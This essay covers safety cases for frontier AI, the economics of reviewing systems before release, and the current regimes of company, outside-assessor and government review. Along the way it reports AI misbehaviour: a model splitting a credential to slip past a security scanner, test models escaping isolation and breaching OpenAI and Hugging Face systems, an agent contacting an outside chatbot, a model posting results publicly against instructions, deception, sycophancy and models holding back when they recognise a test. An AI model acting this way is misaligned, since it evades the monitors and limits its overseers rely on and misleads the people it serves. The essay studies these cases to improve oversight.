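A developer that can't prove a system is safe can still argue that it is. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and proposes using them in both company policies and government regulation of AI.

A safety case begins with a main claim, such as "this agent will not cause unacceptable loss of customers' records", and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. A proof might show that the deletion filter works. A test might show that the agent rarely asks customers to confirm the wrong record, and a practice recovery might show that the backups work. The case also lists its assumptions, for example that no other program can write to the database. A reader who doubts the conclusion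 can look for the claim or assumption that fails, which is hard to do with 200 pages of test scores.

An *inability argument* is one of the simplest kinds of safety case. The developer argues that the system lacks the skill to do the harm, so that it would be safe even if its safeguards failed. This can't work for the record-deleting agent, which deletes records as part of its job. Developers use it mainly for dangerous knowledge. Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot can't substantially help a novice make a biological weapon:

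1. A novice couldn't succeed without expert help in working out why laboratory procedures fail.
2. A model able to give that help would answer at least half of a set of 200 troubleshooting questions correctly.
3. The chatbot answered 40 of them, or 20%.
4. The testers got about as much out of the chatbot as a determined user could.
5. Nobody will make the chatbot substantially more capable after release.

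It follows that the chatbot can't provide the help a novice would need.

Only step 3 is a test result, and it is the strongest part of the argument. With 200 questions, the 95% upper bound on the chatbot's true score is about 25%, well short of half. The other four steps are assumptions. If they were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. If one were false, the chatbot might still be harmless, but we could no longer conclude that from this argument.

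Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, object to relying on evaluations in this way without defending the assumptions behind them. They identify three assumptions, which correspond to steps 1, 2 and 4: that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full ability. They conclude that developers can't currently justify many such assumptions well. They want regulators to make developers state and defend them, and to halt development when the defence is inadequate. This demanding rule would stop some models that are in fact safe, and how reasonable it is depends on how bad the harm from an unsafe model would be.

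Step 4 has failed in practice. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a set of AI research tasks. METR, an independent evaluator, had already got 0.51 from the same model, although Anthropic noted that the two scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing one attempt per task. When it allowed several, the score rose to about 0.72. In the chatbot example, a rise like that would reverse the conclusion. The model may also hold back because it has recognised the test.

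### What company reports left out

In 2025, AI companies published much evidence about dangerous capabilities but often left out the argument connecting it to their conclusions. OpenAI reported four biology tests of its model o3. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three, and OpenAI described it as close to saturating the fourth. OpenAI still concluded that o3 fell short of its threshold for high risk, while describing its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not explain what separated o3 from a model over the threshold, or what result would have changed its conclusion.

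The conclusion may have been right, since a model can answer expert questions about laboratory work and still be little use to a novice doing that work. But that claim needs its own evidence. Without it, the published scores are, if anything, evidence of the danger they were supposed to rule out.

Other companies left similar gaps. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area but published only six multiple-choice results, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for concern and repeatedly noted that the model was less capable than Claude Opus 4. But a model can be less capable than Opus 4 and still be unsafe, and for most of the tests Anthropic didn't explain what its thresholds meant.

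Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Once a company can no longer show that its model lacks a dangerous skill, it has to argue that its safeguards will stop people from using that skill. That claim is much harder to support, because the safeguards have to hold against every possible rewording of a request.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety engineering specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call for a rethink of the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. They define a safety case as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. By that standard, a list of things a model can't do is at most one part of a safety case. A model that is harmless as a chatbot could be dangerous with permission to delete records, so the argument must also cover the permissions, the users and the backups.

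OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover training runs, which can themselves be dangerous when the model has tools and tries to get out of its test environment. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

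The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, and some details of OpenAI's training safety guidelines address this weakness. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, someone from another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer the dissent before senior leaders decide.

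Under the guidelines, OpenAI is also supposed to start pausing every affected training run immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. For this to work, the safety case has to state its assumptions precisely enough that an engineer who finds a flaw in the test environment can tell that the case assumed there was none.

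## Why should people review a system before release when harm cannot be undone?

Somebody has to decide whether the reasons given in a safety case are good enough to release a system. In a *pre-deployment review*, people with the authority to delay or refuse release examine the evidence. Reviews cost money and keep useful products from customers, so they need a justification. The best justification comes from environmental economics.

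### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give the wrong answer when a choice is irreversible and people could learn more before making it. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument using the example of land that its owners can develop now, develop later or leave alone.

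Suppose the land is a forest, and clearing it for farming is worth $10 million. Leaving it alone is worth $30 million if one of its plants yields a drug, which has a 20% chance, and nothing otherwise. The forest's expected value is only $6 million, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends clearing it. But suppose a survey could settle the question within a year. The owners could wait, then keep the forest if the plant is useful and clear it if not:

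20% × $30 million + 80% × $10 million = $14 million

Waiting is therefore worth $4 million more than clearing the forest today, before subtracting a year's lost farm income. In general:

value of waiting = expected value of the best choice after learning − value of the best choice now

Economists call this *quasi-option value*. Fisher proves that it is never negative, because owners who have waited can still do what they would have done anyway. It doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since the owners in the example care only about the average outcome. But if no survey result could change their choice, the value is zero, and owners who wait lose a year's income without gaining anything.

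In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) apply this reasoning to AI. In their model, people gradually learn whether a new technology will be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it can't stop using it. The best policy is to adopt it slowly, starting where a disaster would do the least damage. Unregulated companies can adopt it too fast because other people bear part of the damage. A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, because in the model the damage from a disaster grows with the technology's abilities.

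The model assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. One of the main disagreements about review is whether this is true of AI.

### When a review pays for itself

A review before release is worth its cost when:

chance of a serious defect × chance that the review catches it × loss avoided > cost of the delay

Suppose a system has a 1% chance of a serious defect, a review would catch 60% of such defects, and a defect that reached customers would do $10 billion of permanent damage. The review saves $60 million on average, so it is worthwhile if the delay costs $20 million. Now suppose the developer could withdraw the system and repair most of the damage, reducing the loss to $100 million. The same review would save $0.6 million on average and still cost $20 million, so the developer should skip it.

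The value of a review is proportional to the loss, so the size of the loss matters far more here than it did for the number of clean tests.

A review can also raise false alarms. Suppose each one costs another $200 million in lost sales and unnecessary repairs. If the review wrongly stops 5% of sound systems, false alarms cost about $10 million on average, and the net gain falls from $40 million to about $30 million. If it wrongly stops 20% of them, almost none of the gain remains. At that rate, only about one alarm in 34 would be real, and managers who had seen a few false alarms would be tempted to ignore the next one.

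The 60% has to be the chance that the review changes what happens. If reviewers can't delay the release, the catch rate is zero, however many problems they notice. It is also zero for a six-month pause in which nobody runs new tests or examines the old ones. OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* makes the general point that delay has no benefit when further information can't reduce the ignorance. The catch rate should also exclude defects that the developer's ordinary tests would have found.

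### Which harms can people undo?

A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off within minutes, though that doesn't undo harm already done. If the company has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make it up, it can't even withdraw the model.

| Harm | What withdrawal or repair achieves | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers | Stops new ones, and the developer can issue corrections | Whatever people did because of them |
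| Deleted records | Stops further deletions, and backups restore most records | Records with no backup, and changes since the last one |
| Leaked personal data | Stops further leaks | Copies that other people hold |
| Spread of dangerous knowledge | Stops the system from teaching anyone else | What people have already learned |
| Published model weights | Removes the developer's own copy | Every downloaded copy, which its owner can modify |
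| Deaths | Prevents further deaths | The deaths |

Irreversibility varies in degree within each row. The OECD gives the example of a cleared forest that grows back with different ecological features. Someone can change a leaked password in a minute but can't change a leaked medical history. How much deleted data can be recovered depends on the quality of the backups, as PocketOS found when it learned that its cloud provider had kept some backups. A developer therefore can't classify a failure by looking only at the model.

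Information is especially hard to take back. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to share a research result only inside the company but posted it on a public site. Staff quickly closed the posting, but several other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work. This result was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread the same way.

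Delay can also do irreversible harm, so the permanence of a death isn't enough to settle whether to review a system first. The OECD points out that climate policy involves irreversible losses either way, because societies can't recover money spent on cutting emissions and can't easily reverse the warming if they wait. If a medical AI system would save ten lives a week, a six-week review would lead to 60 deaths that the system could have prevented. With a 1% chance of a serious defect and a 60% chance of catching it, the review would save more lives than the delay loses only if the defect would kill more than 10,000 people. A shorter review, or one that runs while a few hospitals try the system under supervision, might be much easier to justify.

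### Why people, and not only software?

Most testing before a release is already automatic, and a program could compare the results with a list of limits and approve the release itself. The main argument against this is that the program would check only for what somebody thought to specify. In another case that OpenAI describes, a model was trying to get at other systems' private solutions, and a security scanner blocked it after detecting an access credential. The model then split the credential into two pieces and joined them later, so the scanner did not detect it. Each step could look acceptable, but a person who read the whole sequence would have seen what the model was doing.

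OpenAI then built an automatic monitor that examines whole sequences of actions. Software may therefore be able to detect this kind of evasion, but somebody had to recognise the gap before software could cover it.

Human reviewers have blind spots too. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests explored bad scenarios, but none with a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a fixed set of checks, human reviewers can question the list of scenarios, but they may all overlook the same missing one. Adding reviewers from outside the project probably helps more than adding another colleague of the people who wrote the list.

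Reviewers also have to decide which risks are acceptable. Tests might show that an agent will wrongly delete about 36 records a year, but they can't determine whether its work justifies those losses, especially when the customers who lose records aren't the ones who benefit most. A person has to set the limit on wrongful deletions and defend it to those customers, even if a program enforces it.

Someone also has to answer for the decision, and a person who approves a release can be made to explain it and can lose their job over it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), that committee's chair testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed.

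The first of two serious objections to relying on people is that reviewers tend to defer to machines. If an automatic report lists no significant concerns, disagreeing takes effort and may hold up a product that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. Suppose automatic checks catch half of all serious defects, and human reviewers who think for themselves would catch 40% of the rest. In the $10 billion example, the reviewers add $20 million of value, which just covers the cost of the delay. If they accept the automatic report without thinking half the time, they add only $10 million, which is less than the delay costs.

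The other objection is that one person would need decades to check millions of test results. Reviewers who try to read everything will skim, and those who read only an AI-written summary will miss any important result it leaves out.

Both objections seem right about careless reviews, but developers can address them. Reviewers can write down their own judgement before they see the automatic result. They can read a random sample along with the cases where automatic checks disagree, and spend the rest of their time on the assumptions in the safety case. The developer can also hide known failures in the material under review and count how many the reviewers find. If they find hardly any, the developer should change the review or stop paying for it.

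### Approval before release, as with drugs

A company's own reviewers work for the company, which doesn't bear all the losses. Some people therefore want a government agency to decide whether to allow a release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for new drugs in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell call this *approval regulation*. The regulator requires a company to test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may sell it.

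A regulator's power to refuse approval makes the testing requirement much stronger. Companies run more tests than they otherwise would, because the regulator is harder to satisfy than their own managers. They also have reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because it will judge their next product, which is usually the most profitable. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with fines, which large technology companies can include in their annual budgets. *Certified Safe* (2024) likewise urges serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI, but recommends several preparatory steps first.

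The case for reviewing a system before release is strong when the harm would be permanent. A fine or lawsuit after a disaster can't reverse the harm, and the company may not have enough money to pay for it.

Carpenter and Ezell neither endorse nor reject the idea of approving AI models before release. They find that much of what makes approval work for drugs is missing for AI. A drug is a particular molecule, so the experiences of thousands of patients who took it can be combined. People can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after approval, and it isn't clear how much change should count as a new product. The company that offers a model to the public may not have built it, and may know too little about it to test it properly.

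Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Researchers have studied liver damage from drugs for decades, for example, and can estimate its probability. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, let alone their probabilities. An unreleased model also poses a risk that a failed drug on a shelf does not, because someone might steal the model and use it. A regulator that acts only at the point of sale would miss that danger.

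Approval also depends on people who can check what companies do. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI developers. Even drug regulators struggle to get companies to keep the promises they make in return for approval. Companies committed to 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

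Carpenter and Ezell stress that these problems may be temporary. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators could probably detect it, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. In an earlier draft essay, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Carpenter suggests that AI rules may be easier to reverse than rules in other fields. If so, governments could try a limited approval scheme and learn from it, for the same reason that developers might try a system on a few users. But Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

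Approval could also make people careless. Suppose customers of the record-deleting agent keep good backups, so a serious defect would cost $100 million. With a 1% chance of a defect, the expected loss is $1 million. A regulator then approves the agent after a review that catches 60% of defects, and customers decide they no longer need backups. The chance of a defect falls to 0.4%, but the loss if one occurs rises to $10 billion, so the expected loss rises to $40 million even though the agent is safer.

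### Learning from release

OpenAI has long favoured *iterative deployment*, releasing gradually more capable systems and learning from each. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI progress is continuous, so today's system is the best guide to making the next one safe. It says ChatGPT's release looks harmful if one expects AI to advance in sudden jumps, and like a useful lesson otherwise.

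The economic argument for this approach is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) drops the assumption that people learn about dangers simply by waiting, and instead assumes that they learn only by using the technology. Suppose a system brings benefits of $1 billion a year but has a 40% chance of also doing $3 billion of damage a year, and only a year of full use will show whether it does the damage. The expected first-year loss is $0.2 billion.

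Releasing the system is still the right choice if the developer can withdraw it after learning that it is harmful. There is a 60% chance that the system proves harmless and brings in another $1 billion in the second year, and otherwise the developer withdraws it. Over two years, the release is then worth $0.4 billion on average. If nobody can withdraw the system, the second year repeats the expected loss of the first, and the release loses $0.4 billion on average.

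Acemoglu and Lensman thus disagree with Gans mainly about how people learn, and AI is somewhere between their two models. OpenAI's replays of old conversations predicted most kinds of misbehaviour fairly well before release but underestimated one by a factor of about 20. A developer can usually run a limited pilot instead of releasing fully or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, treats such a pilot as a way to gain information while keeping the larger decision open.

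OpenAI's experience in 2026 supports pilots in particular. During limited internal use, its long-running model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added the monitoring described above and restored limited access. A review of the old test results probably would not have found all of these failures. But OpenAI could pause access because the users were its own staff and it was watching them closely, so the case is much weaker evidence for releasing a model to millions of people. Even this small trial led to a public posting that OpenAI couldn't fully take back.

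OpenAI accepts that some future models may be too risky for general release. It suggests restricting such models to trusted users or releasing only the models' outputs. It also says that anyone sharing a model's weights should consider how malicious people might modify the model.

Fortune (2025) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objects that the company's account favours release unless there is overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. That would put the burden of proof in the wrong place for permanent harms. In the $10 billion example, the review pays for itself whenever the chance of a serious defect is above one third of 1%, so a developer can have good reason to wait even if it believes the system is almost certainly fine.

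### Resilience instead of restriction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like that one. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there is no set of similar past events to count and no precise model to work from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and even a tenfold difference can reverse the result of the review calculation. The review gains $40 million at a 1% chance of a defect but loses $14 million at 0.1%.

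Developers still have to choose despite this objection. A developer who skips the review is acting as if the chance is below one third of 1%, even if nobody has written that down. Developers can also base their estimates for deleted records or leaked data on past incidents, so these needn't be as arbitrary as forecasts of human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They argue that a model often lacks the information to identify a harmful request. An employee writing a marketing email and a criminal writing a fraudulent one may ask for the same text. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud no matter which model or person wrote the message. Licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies, and one leaked model could defeat the scheme. They also object on principle to governments restricting people's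 freedom based on beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

These arguments are stronger against government licensing than against review. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the same two writers treat voluntary testing before release as a fairly mild measure. Done well, it could give defenders more time to prepare for new capabilities. The writers expect this extra time to last only months, because openly available models follow close behind the best ones. A few months could still help a hospital that has to fix its software.

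Resilience reduces the loss. Good backups can make the $20 million review unnecessary, and they also protect against defects that a review would miss. This won't work for every harm in the table, since backups can't bring back people who have died. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience also takes time and money that governments have often failed to provide. A developer deciding whether to skip a review therefore has to base the decision on the losses people would suffer with the backups and defences they have on the day of release.

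## Who reviews AI systems before release, and what have reviews caught or missed?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also decide when to release them. Outside experts often test a model first, and some laws make developers publish or report what they find. But no agency in the United States, Britain or the European Union has to approve a general-purpose model before the public can use it. In an essay on AI policy, OpenAI acknowledges that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

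### Reviews inside the companies

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The review covers both the model and its safeguards.

During research, OpenAI relies on monitoring the model and isolating it from the internet, because the company doesn't yet think training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI describes this as a major change in risk. Before allowing this access, the company tests whether the model gets around security restrictions and replays past coding sessions to see how it behaves.

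Public release brings many more users, including some who want to cause harm. OpenAI runs further evaluations at this point and has outsiders test its most capable models. It also reviews the warnings its monitors raised while staff used the model.

OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision, with a board committee overseeing them. Under the company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, they don't release a model if they consider the remaining risk unacceptable. If they accept the risk, they have to record why and what could make that justification fail.

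Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models. A trust that elects most of the company's board can request an outside review of these reports, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August 2026 report. The independent evaluator METR ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot examined risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, so it wasn't a review of a release.

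The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests some models before release by agreement with their developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI listed the British institute and its American counterpart among the outside organizations it had worked with. OpenAI gave its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release. The British institute is not a regulator, and a company that dislikes its findings can still release the model.

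### Disclosure, audit and approval

Suppose the developer of the record-deleting agent has run 10,000 clean tests. Under a *disclosure* rule, the developer has to publish that result. Under an *audit* rule, someone else has to check that the tests took place and that the scoring program would have detected a wrongful deletion. Under an *approval* rule, a regulator can decide that a possible 300 wrongful deletions a day is too many and refuse the release.

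California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is mainly a disclosure law. According to TensorFeed's summary, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators.

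They also have to follow their own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. In the earlier example, delaying a release for a review cost $20 million. If a company had promised such a review and cared only about the fine, it would save money by skipping it, though lawsuits and bad publicity might outweigh the savings.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Developers who sign must set limits on acceptable risk and hold back any model that exceeds them. For their riskiest models, they must send a report to the EU's AI Office and bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators.

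According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering whether reports on its most capable models need updating at least every six months. It also has to revise a report if further training changes what the model can do or if new integrations increase the risk.

Under the AI Act, developers don't need the AI Office to approve a report before they release a model. The European Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to withdraw a model. These powers are strong, but they do little about harms that withdrawal can't undo.

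Both regimes address catastrophes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both, and the severe harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. An agent that wrongly deletes 36 records a year would do far less harm than that, so the developer would use its ordinary judgement to decide whether to release it.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, adds a promise of audits. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed on some, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum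 internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, carry no penalties, and set no deadline for auditors to finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, then release a model in January before the auditor had examined anything.

### Two release decisions at OpenAI

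In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained what had happened the following month in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its standard evaluations and a trial with a small share of users had both looked good, though some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because users in the trial seemed to like it. But people often enjoy flattery, so their approval was weak evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, and might even have been a result of its sycophancy.

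The testers hadn't identified the sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. How far developers can trust testers' instincts also depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose one update in 20 has a serious flaw, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the flawed updates and 30% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would feel uneasy about 40 flawed ones and 285 sound ones, so only about one warning in eight would be right. A warning would then justify spending a few days finding out what is bothering the testers, but not cancelling the update. OpenAI has since committed to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the user figures look good.

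OpenAI faced a similar choice in September 2026, and this time it held the model back. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

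This is good evidence that a company's own review can stop an important release, at least when the company is under unusual scrutiny. It is weaker evidence that such reviews detect problems well, because nobody knows how many models with similar faults would have passed. It also doesn't show how much people add to automatic tests, since the tests seem to have revealed the problem and the people had to decide how much it mattered.

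OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As with other repairs, better results on the failed tests would be only weak evidence about other kinds of deception.

### What outside assessors can see and publish

OpenAI's own staff made both of those decisions. Outside assessors don't answer to the company's managers, but they depend on the company for access, and often for permission to publish.

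In 2025, OpenAI restricted what its external assessors could publish. Contract excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish and had to keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI said it checked publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. Even so, an assessor who found a serious problem in an unreleased model could report it to OpenAI but needed permission to warn anyone else.

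Private reviews can still be useful. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed it in response to their comments. The company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. The review was well timed, because OpenAI could not recall the weights after publishing them.

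In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with four organisations taking part:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it.
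- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks examining the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on each request for further access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined and whether restrictions affected its conclusions. It will also give the full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's board.

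*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar terms for Apollo. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

These terms are better than those of 2025 because readers can at least learn that something is missing. Critics object that the terms fall well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees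 tell assessors what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the original promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to make the assessments deeper, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. There are good security reasons to keep visitors out of some systems, but if OpenAI has to approve each new contact, it will know about conversations that an employee with an awkward concern may want to keep private. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

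An assessor who hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be lenient, even if unpaid. METR's work with Anthropic is some evidence that assessors don't always give in to this pressure.

### What METR found at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a critical review of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". If METR had seen only the evidence in the report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

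Anthropic's release decision may therefore have been right even though its stated reasons were inadequate. A reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was true would have missed the weak argument, and the same argument might lead to a false conclusion about a more capable model.

Anthropic nevertheless gave METR much deeper access that autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, which METR could also read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the speedup had plausibly exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less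 than two".

Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to how fast AI accelerates its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

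No outsider could have found this discrepancy by reading the public report, which is a strong argument for giving reviewers private access. The discrepancy isn't good evidence that Anthropic was hiding a known danger, because the gap between its two versions was small compared with the uncertainty. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

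Readers can't check that estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to move faster.

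McCandlish's argument has some force, since publishing a recipe for faster AI development could itself be dangerous, but it doesn't rule out telling a government. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, urges the US Congress to obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary. Officials could then examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

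### When review before release comes too late

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities internally. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models had reduced safeguards so that the test could measure the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

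A review before public release could not have prevented this. The harm came from a test meant to find out how dangerous the models were, and the main model involved might never have reached such a review because, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had no plans to release it.

OpenAI gives several reasons why research can be riskier than ordinary use. Models in research haven't finished their safety training. Researchers may also run them on a much larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on one mathematical problem. And during training, models take huge numbers of actions that no person looks at individually.

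eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations.

OpenAI responded by pausing some training and rebuilding its research systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. Isolation failed again on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours.

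OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide whether to give the order. If the system detects that a model has reached the internet, it now stops the job automatically, without waiting for a person to decide.

Reviews therefore have to begin before a model can do harm, which may be months before release. OpenAI's review before staff use and its proposal to require safety documentation before training continues are steps in this direction. Outside scrutiny hasn't moved as far. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use in only some cases, and Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under those terms, assessors who found a danger like the one in July could tell the board's safety committee but not the public.

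### Time and skill

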